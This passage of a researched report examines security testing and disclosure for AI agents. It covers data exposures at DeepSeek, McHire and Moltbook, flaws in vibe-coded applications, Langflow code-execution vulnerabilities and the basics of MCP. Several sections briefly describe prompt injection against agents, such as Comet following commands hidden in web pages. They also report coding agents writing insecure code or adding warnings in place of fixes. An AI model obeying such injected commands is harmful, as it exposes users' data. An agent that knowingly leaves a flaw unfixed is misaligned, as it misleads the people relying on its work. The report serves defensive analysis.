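| Safety or trust framework | 15 |
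| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| System card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Documented third-party testing | 3 |

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model or product and the tests it went through. Four of the 30 agents had their own cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Even that count may be too high, because the published entry for Claude Code, the best documented of the 30, cites the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model the product can run on. That card includes a section on the misuse of agents.

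Nearly all of the 30 products rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, but each adds its own code, tools and permissions, which tests of the model alone do not cover. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model may falsely reassure regulators and buyers.

The 18 bug bounties and disclosure programmes mostly bring in reports after release, so they are poor evidence that anyone tested the products beforehand.

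### Why "none found" does not mean "none done"

The researchers wrote "None found" when they could not find public information and "None" only when they could confirm that something did not exist. The 25 and 23 are counts of missing public information. A developer may run a penetration test before every release and keep the reports private, perhaps because they describe flaws that its engineers have not yet fixed. Some developers show such reports to large customers under a confidentiality agreement.

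HubSpot, which makes business software, has a platform for building agents called Breeze. A firm called PacketLabs ran a penetration test on it, but the researchers found no published method or results. Outsiders can learn that the test took place, but not whether the testers tried prompt injection, which of the platform's tools they could reach or what they found.

The researchers also found no safety evaluation or third-party test of Comet, a browser from the search company Perplexity that has a built-in agent. Perplexity had published research on defending agents against prompt injection, but in 2025 outside researchers showed that Comet could follow commands hidden in web pages, and that a specially written link could extract data from services connected to it. The public record doesn't show whether Perplexity tested for such attacks and missed these, or didn't test for them at all.

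Most buyers can't tell a tested product from an untested one. A bank might persuade a vendor to share its test reports, but a dentist's office that pays monthly for the same product is unlikely to get them.

The index covers only prominent, general-purpose agents, so its results may not hold for smaller companies or specialised products such as tools that screen job applicants. It also relied mainly on searches in English and Mandarin, so it may have missed documents in other languages.

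### Safety results and security results

The missing safety results might not have covered security. According to Staufer and colleagues, OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent for false statements, fairness, compliance with its usage policies, help with weapons of mass destruction and "cyber capabilities", among other things. Tests of cyber capabilities measure how well an AI system could help someone attack other people's computers, not whether someone could break into the agent's own servers or read another user's files.

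Some tests serve both purposes, such as attempting prompt injection or a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its rules).

The researchers found that companies selling agent platforms to businesses tend to define safety as compliance and data protection, and publish little about how their agents behave. Such a company might test its code carefully and still count among the 25 with no safety results. The index is therefore good evidence that makers disclose little about testing, but much weaker evidence of how often they test security.

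### Certificates and tests

Compliance certificates were the most common assurance in the index. Companies that sell software to other businesses often list SOC 2 and ISO 27001 on their websites, and a buyer could easily take either one as proof that someone had tried to break into the product.

In a SOC 2 audit, an independent accounting firm examines whether a service company's controls are suitably designed. In the more demanding Type II audit, the firm also checks whether the controls worked over a period, often several months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate confirms that an organisation has a system for identifying risks, assigning responsibility and choosing controls. The company defines which parts of its business either audit covers, so a new AI product may not be included.

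Suppose the maker of the shop's assistant undergoes a SOC 2 audit. The company's rules require a second programmer to approve every change to the code. The auditor picks 25 changes and finds an approval for each. One of them connected the refund function to the chat, and the function still pays any sum to any account. The auditor correctly finds that the company follows its rule, but has no reason to test the refund function.

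A company that passes a general compliance audit is more likely to keep logs and to close the accounts of employees who leave. An auditor may also ask for evidence that the company commissions penetration tests, but any evidence about a particular product would be in the test reports, which the certificate does not include. Staufer and colleagues did not count these audits as third-party tests because they were looking for tests of the agent itself.

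### The AI Risk Quadrant

A second review covers more agents and focuses on security. In *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) scored 100 agents in ten classes, including coding agents, browser agents and agents that answer customer calls. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) calls them independent researchers, although their report is on the website of Adversa AI, an AI security company.

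Each agent gets three scores. "Attack surface" measures how easily someone could compromise it, using ten weighted factors adjusted for published vulnerabilities. "Blast radius" measures how much damage a compromised agent could do, and "defence controls" measures how well its protections limit the risk. The agents fall into four groups based on their attack surface and defences.

| Attack surface | Defences | Share of the 100 agents |
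|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 40% |
| Low | High | 33% |
| Low | Low | 16% |
| High | High | 11% |

The 11% of agents in Help Net Security's headline were put in that group based on scores for documents and other evidence, not by passing a test. The researchers chose the weights and the boundaries between groups. A third of the agents had strong defences and more limited capabilities, and one of those might be the better choice for a buyer with a narrow task.

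The authors also report that 83% of the defences vendors claim are not publicly verifiable. Only 17% of the credit they gave for defences rested on public evidence, such as published research, code that anyone can inspect or documented compliance. Neelou told Help Net Security that most vendors claim certain controls, or their buyers expect those controls, but the technical evidence remains weak. Some of the agents in the best-defended groups may therefore be there because of protections that nobody outside the company has confirmed.

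Staufer and colleagues found no information on third-party testing for 23 of 30 agents, or 77%. Both this figure and the 83% support the conclusion that outsiders can check very little of what makers do about security, but they are not directly comparable because the 83% is a share of points for defences and the 77% is a share of products.

Neelou and colleagues found the least evidence for the controls that would limit damage most. One of these is sandboxing, which confines an agent to a closed-off environment so that it cannot reach the rest of the computer if it is hijacked. They advise buyers to require sandboxing that the vendor has documented and tested, and to score each product both as the vendor ships it and as the customer has set it up. The two scores can differ by more than the average scores of different classes of agent do, so a vendor's test of the default version may reveal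 little about the version a customer uses.

Coding agents and agents that operate a computer had the largest attack surfaces and the weakest defences. According to Neelou, employees also tend to adopt these products without going through the purchasing department. If so, the review processes that 64% of organisations reported to the World Economic Forum are most likely to miss the agents that most need review.

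Researchers look hardest at popular agents, so a short list of published vulnerabilities doesn't show that an agent is secure. The paper advises buyers to assume that an agent with no published vulnerabilities is unexamined rather than safe.

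## Exposed user data at DeepSeek, McHire and Moltbook

Without being asked, outside researchers tested DeepSeek, McHire and Moltbook and found that strangers could read users' data because basic access controls were missing. Finding the problems took them between a few minutes and a few hours. All three services run on servers that their companies own or rent, so users had no software to inspect or update and depended entirely on the companies' checks.

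### DeepSeek's open database

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, attracted worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 and cost less to use. Wiz, a cloud-security firm, examined the company's systems from outside and found about 30 DeepSeek web addresses open to the internet. Most looked harmless, such as the chat page, a status page and the documentation for developers.

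A server accepts connections through numbered ports, and websites normally use ports 80 and 443. Wiz also checked other ports and found two open ones, 8123 and 9000, on two of the addresses. They led to a database that required no password and ran ClickHouse, a program companies often use to store logs. Within minutes of starting, the researchers had opened the database's built-in query page in a browser, typed a command and got back a list of tables.

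One table held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January 2025. They included users' chats in plain text, details of DeepSeek's internal systems, and API keys, which are secret strings that programs use in place of passwords. Anyone who found the database had full control of it. Depending on its settings, they might also have been able to copy files from the server, but Wiz did not try.

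DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported the exposure, though Wiz gives no exact times. Wiz published its findings on 29 January, according to Fortune (2025). The number of people affected is unclear, because one conversation can produce many log entries. The date of the first log entry also doesn't show how long the database had been open.

A routine port scan from outside the company's network would have caught this exposure. The tester lists the company's addresses, checks which ports respond and tries to connect without a password. A company can automate this and run it every night, but the hard part is keeping the list complete. One of the two addresses began with "dev", a common label for development machines, which are easy to leave out of a test of the main product.

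### McHire and the password 123456

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit staff through McHire. Applicants chat with a bot called Olivia, made by the company Paradox.ai, which collects their contact details and preferred shifts and gives them a personality test. In mid-2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry noticed complaints on Reddit about Olivia's nonsensical answers and spent a few hours looking at the site. They describe what they found in *Would you like an IDOR with that?*

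They applied for a job and tried prompt injection on Olivia, but it failed because the bot seemed to be limited to preset replies. Then they found the login page for restaurant owners, which had a small link for Paradox.ai staff. They entered 123456 as both username and password and became administrators of a test restaurant.

The test restaurant's staff were all Paradox.ai employees, so the login had not yet exposed any real applicants. Carroll and Curry applied for one of its jobs and watched the requests the site sent to display their application. One contained a record number, about 64,185,742. When they lowered the number, the server returned the details of a real McDonald's applicant. McHire's server let any logged-in user open any record, without checking whether it belonged to that user's restaurant. This flaw is called an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), and it is the same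 as the missing order check in the online shop example.

The details included names, email addresses, phone numbers, home addresses and the answers that applicants had given. The server also returned a token that would let someone log in as the applicant.

Carroll and Curry could not find a security contact at Paradox.ai and had to email people there at random. They reported the flaws to Paradox.ai and McDonald's at 5:46 pm Eastern time on 30 June. By 7:31 pm the password no longer worked. At 10:18 pm the next day, after the researchers asked for an update, Paradox.ai confirmed that it had fixed both flaws.

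The company's statement, *Responsible Security Update* (2025), says it fixed both within a few hours. It says the researchers downloaded seven chat records, five of which contained personal information, and that nobody else had logged in to the account since 2019. Communications of the ACM reports that McDonald's also emphasised that the researchers viewed only five records. But Carroll and Curry chose to stop there, so this figure doesn't show how many records an attacker could have taken.

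The figure of 64 million also needs care because it comes from the record number, not from a count of people. Paradox.ai says most of the records were not tied to a candidate and contained no personal information. If so, fewer than about 32 million records contained personal information, which would still be a very large exposure.

Paradox.ai had commissioned penetration tests, and it admits none of them found the problem. It does not describe what the tests covered. The testers may have examined only the pages that customers use, or the company may not have told them about an account it had forgotten.

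Paradox.ai announced in February 2019 that it had completed ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II audits (Krebs on Security, 2025). The company told Krebs that its contractors did not have to meet its internal security standards at the time, and that this had since changed.

Krebs also found that in June 2025 malware stole hundreds of passwords from the device of a Paradox.ai developer, who had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large customers. Paradox.ai replied that few of the stolen passwords still worked.

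Two simple tests would have caught the flaws in McHire. In the first, a tester tries common passwords on every login page, including the one for staff. In the second, a tester opens accounts at two restaurants, logs in to one and requests an applicant's record from the other. An automatic scanner could easily miss the flaw in record access because it has no information about which restaurant should see which record, but a person can check for it in minutes.

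### Moltbook's missing access rules

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. It opened on 28 January 2026, according to AI CERTs' *Wiz Reveals Moltbook Database Security Breach, 1.5M Keys Exposed*, and quickly became popular. Its founder wrote on X, "I didn't write a single line of code for @moltbook". He said he had a vision for the design and AI built it.

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the firm's researchers browsed the site as ordinary users and read the code it sent to their browsers. Within minutes they found the address of Moltbook's database and a key to it. The database ran on Supabase, a popular hosting service. This kind of Supabase key is meant to be public and only identifies the project. Rules inside the database, known as row-level security, are supposed to determine which rows each visitor may read or change.

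Moltbook had not set up these rules, so the key gave anyone full access to the database. Without logging in, Wiz requested the names and secret tokens of three agents, and the database returned them.

The database exposed about 4.75 million records. They included 1.5 million agent tokens, each of which gave full control of an agent's account, and 35,000 email addresses, 29,631 of them from a sign-up list for a planned developer product. The database also held 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which included keys to other services, such as OpenAI's.

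The 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, so the token count greatly overstates the number of people affected. Fortune (2026) also reported that Moltbook had no way to tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person running a script.

Visitors could also change the data, which Wiz confirmed by editing a live post. An attacker could have used this conventional flaw for large-scale prompt injection by hiding instructions in posts that thousands of agents were reading.

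Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January and sent the details 18 minutes later. Moltbook closed the tables that held the tokens and the owners' details by 23:29, and those with private messages by 00:13. Wiz then discovered that anyone could still edit posts. After Moltbook fixed that, Wiz found more open tables, including the sign-up list. Moltbook closed the last of them at 01:00, just over three hours after Wiz's first message. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same problem independently.

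A developer could have found the flaw before release by listing every table in the database, then trying to read and change each one with the public key and no login. This test would also have reduced the four rounds of repairs to one.

### Software that AI writes and nobody reviews

Wiz links the Moltbook exposure to vibe coding, in which a person describes an application to an AI agent and releases the result with little or no code review. One case can't show that vibe coding was to blame, because human programmers also forget access controls. The McHire test account, for example, dates from 2019 or earlier, before AI could build such a site.

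The best evidence on the wider problem comes from *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* by Deng, Fan and Meng (2026). They searched GitHub, a site where developers publish code, for traces of the AI coding products Claude Code and Lovable. They kept only projects in which AI had written the first version and at least 90% of both the changes and the lines of code. This left 9,041 applications, 96% of which were web applications. About one in nine of the web applications was online, and they picked 200 of those at random.

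Two AI agents, each working with two sets of auditing instructions, searched every application for flaws and produced 11,150 raw reports. The researchers merged duplicates and used another agent to check whether an attacker could reach each flaw. Two researchers then independently examined the remaining flaws and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable.

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw, and the median among those 182 was six. The researchers rated about two-thirds of the flaws as high or critical in severity. Broken access control, the most common problem, affected 64% of the applications. One application went live with a note in its login code to add password checking later. Anyone who entered a registered user's email address could log in as that user.

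More than half of the flaws arose because the agent left out a security measure that the user hadn't asked for, such as checking permissions on the server. An experienced developer might have known to ask for this check, but the founder of a vibe-coded product may not, and the application can still work in a demonstration without it.

Deng and colleagues also cite a 2025 CVE entry, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, for sites built with Lovable. Those sites had inadequate row-level security rules, so strangers could read user data. This kind of flaw, which Moltbook also had, was therefore publicly known before Moltbook opened.

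The study shows that many applications go live with serious flaws that an audit can find. It has no comparison group of applications written by people, so it doesn't show that AI made the code less secure. It also covers only open-source projects, most of them built within a month. A company with security staff might get better results from the same coding agent.

In a more artificial setting, Blain and Noiseux (2026, *Broken by Default*) gave seven models 500 prompts each, asking for short pieces of code in areas where security matters, such as password storage and memory allocation. Their checking tool flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 samples. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were not the strongest available at the time.

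For 1,055 findings, the tool calculated an input that would trigger the flaw. A typical example is code that reserves memory for a list without checking that the list's length is reasonable. A huge length can make the size calculation overflow, so the program reserves too little memory. In a finished application, other code might reject such a length first, so a proof about the sample doesn't always mean that an attacker could exploit the product. The authors founded Cobalt AI, the company behind the tool (not the penetration-testing firm Cobalt), so they have an interest in showing that it finds many flaws.

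### Whether it helps to ask for secure code

If most flaws come from requirements that users never mention, mentioning security in the prompt might prevent them. Deng and colleagues tested this on 70 of the flaws they had found. For each, they restored the code to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent to build the same feature again. They did this three times per flaw with each of eight combinations of model, prompt and tools, for a total of 1,680 runs.

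GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range model, reproduced the flaw in 25.7% of runs when given a short prompt like one a non-expert might write. Adding that the code should be "ready for production" cut this to 11.0%, and a reusable set of security instructions worked almost as well. Asking the agent to review its own changes made little difference.

A long, technical prompt made things worse, raising the rate to 45.7%. The researchers think the agent followed the detailed instructions too literally and did less to fill in missing security measures. This is a problem for users who include technical details they don't fully understand to sound professional. A stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, did no better than Terra with the short prompt.

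In 90 of the 434 runs in which the flaw returned, the agent mentioned the risk in its notes. It often added a warning or a comment in the code instead of fixing the problem.

Blain and Noiseux saw a smaller benefit. They repeated 50 of their prompts on five models with an instruction to follow security best practices, and the share of flawed samples fell by only four percentage points. Asking models to review their own code for security worked better, and they identified 70 of 89 flawed samples as vulnerable.

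Newer models may need less help to write secure code. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested Claude Code with the model Sonnet 5.5 on 48 tasks, five times each. A general request for security raised the share of secure programs from 87.1% to 91.2%, but the share that worked fell from 94.2% to 88.8%. The share that were both secure and working hardly changed. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that a similar request led to a substantial improvement when Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 wrote the server side of an application from scratch.

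Specific security requirements can help more than a general request. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Code*, had recent models write network programs, including a DNS resolver, which looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. A resolver can protect itself against forged answers by randomly mixing upper- and lower-case letters in its query and rejecting any reply that doesn't repeat them exactly. When asked which checks a resolver needs, 13 of 14 models named this one. But none of the 42 resolvers they wrote included it, because the security specification they were given didn't mention it. When the researchers added the check to the specification, the attack it guards against succeeded much less often.

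| Study | Addition to the prompt or specification | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | "Ready for production" | Runs in which a known flaw returned | 25.7% | 11.0% |
| Deng and colleagues | A reusable set of security instructions | The same | 25.7% | 11.9% |
| Deng and colleagues | "Review your changes" | The same | 25.7% | 23.8% |
| Blain and Noiseux | Follow security best practices | Samples with a flaw | 64.8% | 60.8% |
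| *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* | Write secure as well as working code | Programs both secure and working | 86.7% | 87.9% |
| Li and colleagues | The missing check, stated explicitly | Successful attacks of that type | 100% | 34% |

The rows measure different things, so only the change within each row is meaningful. Asking for security is worthwhile, especially by naming the checks that a product needs. But a user who can name them all already knows a good deal about security. Even then, a third of the attacks on the resolvers succeeded, so someone still has to test the result.

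### Laboratory prompts and real development

Many studies of AI-generated code use tasks in which mistakes are likely. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026), for example, used 81 prompts designed to produce particular kinds of flaw. Such prompts are sensible for comparing models, but the resulting percentages don't apply to ordinary programming, much of which involves no passwords or file uploads.

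Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked three chatbots for scripts that an office worker might realistically want, such as one that emails a list of people. They then had Claude Code list up to five vulnerabilities in each of the nine scripts. It found 45, the maximum, so the count reflects their limit more than the quality of the scripts.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on work closer to professional development. The researchers collected 186 features from open-source projects in which a human programmer had introduced a vulnerability that was later fixed. They removed each feature, asked agents to write it again, and tested the new code for both function and security. The best agent wrote working code for 57% of the features, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure. Telling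 it the exact type of weakness to avoid raised this to 15.1%.

Endor Labs, a security company, has tested newer models on that study's tasks in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. In April 2026, the coding product Cursor with GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% for working code and 24.0% for secure code. Claude Fable 5.1 later ranked first on both measures, though Endor Labs found signs that the model was recalling published fixes in that run. The study's researchers chose features that human programmers had got wrong the first time, so the low scores don't show that AI is worse than people at these tasks.

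Deng and colleagues argue that such benchmarks miss much of what happens in vibe coding. The agent in a benchmark usually adds something to an existing application, and the researchers test for a flaw they already have in mind. When vibe coding, the agent may also choose the database, design the login system and decide which data the browser can reach. Testing an agent on a single function would not have revealed Moltbook's missing database rules.

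*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* finds that agents write less secure code when the surrounding code is insecure than when it is secure. A benchmark score may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will perform in a particular company's software.

Results also vary by chance. In the replay experiment, repeating a task with the same code and settings produced both secure and insecure results in 22% of cases, so a developer who gets a secure login page from an agent can't assume that the next one will be secure.

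### Flaws outside the model

The flaws at DeepSeek, McHire and Moltbook were all outside the model. Wiz reached DeepSeek's database through an open port. AI may have written Moltbook's faulty code, but strangers got in through the database without having to trick a model. At McHire, Carroll and Curry first attacked the chatbot without success, then got in through the staff login.

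## Langflow and AI servers left open to the internet

Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI applications. Unlike with DeepSeek, McHire and Moltbook, organisations install it on their own machines, so each has to install security fixes itself and decide whether strangers can reach its server. Since early 2025, researchers have repeatedly found ways for strangers to run code on Langflow servers, and attackers have used several of them.

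### Why Langflow runs its users' code

A Langflow user builds an application by drawing a diagram, called a flow. One box might take a customer's question, a second search the company's documents and a third send the results to a model. Each box runs a short Python program that users can edit. For example, a developer can write a few lines to connect an unusual database, and the server runs those lines along with the rest of the flow.

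Anyone with a Langflow account can run any code on the server. Sunkavally (2025), in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, calls this "remote code execution as a feature". Langflow does not sandbox the code, so it can do whatever Langflow itself can do, such as read the keys to the company's model accounts and databases. If the server is open to the internet, the login is the main barrier that keeps outsiders from running code on it.

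The company that created Langflow has changed hands twice. DataStax bought it in 2024, and IBM bought DataStax in 2025, according to The Stack.

### A code checker that ran the code

Langflow has a feature that checks whether a user's code is valid. It picked out the definitions in the code and had Python process them. Python immediately evaluates some expressions attached to a function definition, even though it doesn't normally run the function itself, and an attacker could place commands in those expressions. Because the feature also required no login, this flaw (CVE-2025-3248) let anyone who could reach a Langflow server take it over, even if its owner had set up passwords.

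Sunkavally's team at Horizon3, which sells automated penetration testing, noticed the suspicious function within minutes of opening the source code. The function had been there since Langflow's earliest versions, about two years earlier. A reviewer could have found it before release by listing the functions that work without a login and checking what each does with its input. Static analysis tools can also search for the Python command that runs text as code.

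Horizon3 reported the flaw on 22 February 2025 and tried three more channels over the next four days before DataStax acknowledged it. The developers added a fix to the code on 5 March and released it in version 1.3.0 on 31 March. Someone outside both companies published a working attack on 9 April. On 5 May, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, according to SC Media's *Critical 9.8 Langflow RCE bug added to CISA vulnerability list*. Saeed Abbasi of the security firm Qualys said attackers had already used the flaw to install cryptocurrency-mining programs.

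The repair required users to log in before using the checking function. The function could still run code, but as Sunkavally points out, every logged-in user could do that anyway. The repair was sensible for that one function, but it protected the server only if no other function let people run the same Python command without logging in.

### The same command by another route

In February 2026, a researcher found another such function and described it on HackerNoon. Langflow lets users publish a flow, for example as a chatbot that anyone with the link can use without an account. The function behind public flows was supposed to load the owner's saved flow, but it also accepted a complete flow from the visitor. That option was meant for logged-in users who wanted to try out unsaved changes. The flaw, CVE-2026-33017, let a stranger send a flow containing their own code, which the server would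 run.

Adding a login this time would have broken every public chatbot, so the developers had to stop the function from accepting visitors' flows. The researcher had started from the 2025 repair and looked for the same pattern elsewhere in the code. Under the SDL, Microsoft's engineers did this kind of search on their own code after each reported flaw.

Langflow's team responded after about two weeks, on 10 March, and accepted a fix the same day. It first closed the security advisory without publishing it, which would have left the flaw without a CVE number and users without automatic alerts. The team published the advisory after the researcher explained this. The maintainer handling the report said the process was new to them.

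Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes how the security company set up vulnerable Langflow servers as decoys within hours of the flaw's advisory, which appeared on GitHub at 20:05 UTC on 17 March. The first attack came 20 hours after the advisory, when Sysdig knew of no public attack code. Over 48 hours, attacks came from six internet addresses, four of which probably belonged to one operator. The most advanced attacker searched the decoys for passwords and keys. The decoys are good evidence of how fast attackers moved, but they can't show how many real servers were compromised.

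For four weeks after the advisory, deployers could only install an unfinished test build, block the vulnerable function or take Langflow offline. The first fixed release, version 1.9.0, came out on 14 April, according to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026). Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, ran a public attack against the earlier version 1.8.2 and took control of the server. Yet the release notes for 1.8.2 mentioned a repair, and the US National Vulnerability Database listed that version as safe, so deployers who trusted the database would not have known they needed to take any of these steps.

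### The file-upload flaw

The security company Tenable found a different flaw in the function that stores uploaded files. Langflow did not check the file name that the sender supplied, so a specially written name could place the file anywhere on the server instead of in the uploads folder. An attacker who can overwrite a program's files can often then run code.

Tenable tried to contact the maintainers three times in January and February 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026), and published the flaw as CVE-2026-5027 in late March. On 9 June, Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said that attackers were using it to write what looked like test files. Tenable lists 1.9.0 as the repaired version, which means the maintainers took about three months to acknowledge and fix the flaw, though The Stack says they took six.

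| Flaw | What a stranger could do | Reported to the maker | Fixed release | First sign of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Run code | 22 February 2025 | 31 March 2025 | By 5 May 2025 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Run code | 25 February 2026 | 14 April 2026 | 18 March 2026 |
| CVE-2026-5027 | Write files, if automatic login was on | January 2026 | 14 April 2026 | By 9 June 2026 |

One Langflow flaw let strangers read the secret key Langflow uses to sign its login tokens, and so log in as anyone. GitHub published the advisory on 20 March 2026, but CrowdSec saw no attempts to exploit the flaw until 19 August, five weeks after someone added it to a popular scanning tool. By the end of August, attempts had come from 275 IP addresses. CrowdSec could not confirm that any succeeded, and it warns that one attacker can use many addresses.

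### Repairing single bugs

Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-33309* explains that an earlier patch to the upload function checked file names in web requests but left the storage code without any check that a file stayed in its folder. An uploaded file's name could bypass the patch's check, so the problem came back under a new CVE number. A check in the storage code would have covered every function that saves a file.

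The function for public flows also needed further fixes. In August 2026, IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization* reported that the function passed another unchecked input to the storage code. The same bulletin called a different flaw "an incomplete fix of a prior remediation".

As a broader measure, Langflow's developers added a setting that lets an administrator forbid custom code. But IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple remote code execution vulnerabilities* says that one component did not apply the setting, so a logged-in user could bypass the ban. On 1 September 2026, Arghire reported attacks on another flaw that let strangers run code, in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*.

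According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), CISA's catalogue listed six Langflow flaws by the end of October. That week IBM announced four more, two of them critical and exploitable without an account, and published records for a further 29. The large number is partly a good sign, because people are now looking for flaws and IBM publishes what they find. But the repeated bypasses are strong evidence that, for most of this period, the maker blocked individual routes of attack but left the dangerous command and weak storage code in place. Running each flow in a sandbox would not stop every attack, but it would limit what a successful attacker could reach.

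Other tools that connect applications to models have had similar problems. In October 2026, Fadilpašić (2026) reported flaws in LiteLLM, a program that passes an application's requests to different model providers, in *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*. He said users should patch immediately.

### Automatic login

For most of Langflow's history, a setting called automatic login was on by default. It signed in every visitor as an administrator without asking for a password. This is convenient for a developer trying Langflow on a laptop, but on a server that the internet can reach, it gives everyone the administrator's powers. It also makes other flaws worse, because anyone can then exploit flaws that normally require an account, such as the one in file uploads. A comment in Langflow's code warned that the setting "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development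 environments".

Opinion has shifted on whether Langflow's open default was a vulnerability. In 2025, Sunkavally called four older Langflow CVEs "questionable" because they seemed to assume that the server had no login or that the attacker already had a password. That view treats an open server as the deployer's choice. In July 2026, IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* gave the open default its own CVE number and a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Anyone who could reach the server could get an administrator token valid for a year. IBM's position fits the CVE Program's rule that an insecure default is usually a vulnerability.

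IBM told users to upgrade to version 1.10.1, but automatic login was still on by default in version 1.12.8, which came out on 22 October. Version 1.13.0, released the same day, turned it off. Langflow's *API keys and authentication* says that the server now won't start until the deployer sets a password. This comes closer than the earlier repairs to removing a whole class of problem because it requires a login for many functions at once, but it doesn't protect functions that are meant to work without one.

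The new default also doesn't override an old configuration file that explicitly turns automatic login on. Login sessions and keys that the server issued before the upgrade keep working. The documentation still lists another open default that IBM criticised in July, which lets pages on any website send requests to a Langflow server with the visitor's login attached.

### What internet scans can show

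Scanning companies such as Censys send requests to large numbers of internet addresses and record the responses. Censys found more than 500 Langflow servers in April 2025 and about 7,000 by June 2026. Langflow became much more popular over that period, so the increase doesn't mean that its users became more careless. Not all 7,000 servers were open to strangers. Sunkavally believed in 2025 that most of the exposed servers required a login.

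Scans of other AI software have produced larger numbers. In January 2026, SentinelOne and Censys reported 175,000 exposed servers running Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in September, researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, addresses where AI software answers requests. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, a check that a web server makes before it responds to a request. The other 98% were not necessarily open, because software with its own login page may keep strangers out without such a gate.

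A scan can show that a server responds, whether it requires a password before answering a particular request, and often which program and version it runs. It usually doesn't reveal who owns the server or whether the data on it matters. Some of the servers may be decoys like Sysdig's, which are designed to look vulnerable. The count excludes servers on a company's internal network, although an employee or an intruder could reach them.

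Scans of whole companies have further limits. Black Kite, which rates companies' security for their customers, found critical unpatched vulnerabilities at 34.2% of 18,160 AI companies, or about 6,200, according to eSecurity Planet's *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (2026). An outsider who infers a flaw from a version number can be wrong because the company may have applied the fix without changing the number, or the number may look safe when the software is not, as with Langflow 1.8.2. A company with one forgotten test server also counts the same as one whose main product is vulnerable.

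The scans are evidence that anyone who looks can reach thousands of AI servers, which gives attackers many places to try a flaw like CVE-2026-33017 when it becomes public. None of these figures shows that AI companies or servers are less secure than others. Companies leave conventional software open too, as DeepSeek did with its database. A fair comparison would require running the same scan, in the same month, on conventional software of similar age and popularity, or on companies of similar size.

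### The maker's share and the deployer's

Langflow's documentation says never to expose the server directly to the internet without further protection, but someone at each organisation with an exposed server chose to make it reachable. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular told The Stack that many companies don't know how many such tools they run. He said teams put them on public addresses to show a prototype to a colleague, and nobody is responsible for patching them. He blamed both immature security at fast-moving open-source projects and "users who deploy first and secure never".

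But this behaviour is predictable, and the maker is in the best position to plan for it. According to CrowdSec, Langflow's operators are usually developers and platform engineers, not security staff, and a server often starts as an internal prototype. The maker can change the default once for all new installations instead of relying on thousands of people to read the same warning.

Some deployers who followed the advice to turn off automatic login were still exposed. Horizon3's *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability* describes how versions up to 1.10.1 created an administrator account with the same fixed password on every server. Langflow was supposed to remove this account when a deployer turned automatic login off, but it failed to do so if anyone had already used automatic login, so strangers could still log in with the fixed password.

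Blame also depends on whether a fix was available at the time. The maker was mostly responsible during the four weeks when CVE-2026-33017 was public and no release fixed it. When VulnCheck reported attacks on the upload flaw in June, the fix had been available for eight weeks, so deployers that had not installed it had a much weaker excuse.

The new default is harder to adopt because Langflow introduced it so late. People who used automatic login for years never saw the password Langflow had generated for their account, and if they upgrade without setting a new one, they cannot sign in to reach their flows. Langflow tells these users to recover their flows by temporarily turning automatic login back on, and to keep the server off the internet until they have finished.

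## The Model Context Protocol and the servers built on it

Langflow is one of many AI products that can connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The maker of a service writes one connector, called an MCP server, and any assistant that follows the standard can use it. Anthropic gave the standard to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, according to *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026).

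### One request, step by step

Suppose the online shop runs an MCP server for its stock database, and an employee asks an assistant how many lamps are left. The assistant's application contains an MCP client, which requests a list of tools from the server. The server returns each tool's name, description and inputs. The application passes this list to the model along with the question, and the model returns a request to call the stock-checking tool with "lamp" as the input.

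The client sends this request to the server as a short structured message. A sample in Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* consists mainly of the tool's name, its arguments and some details about the client. The server runs the tool's code, which queries the database and returns the number 14. The application passes this result to the model, which writes the reply.

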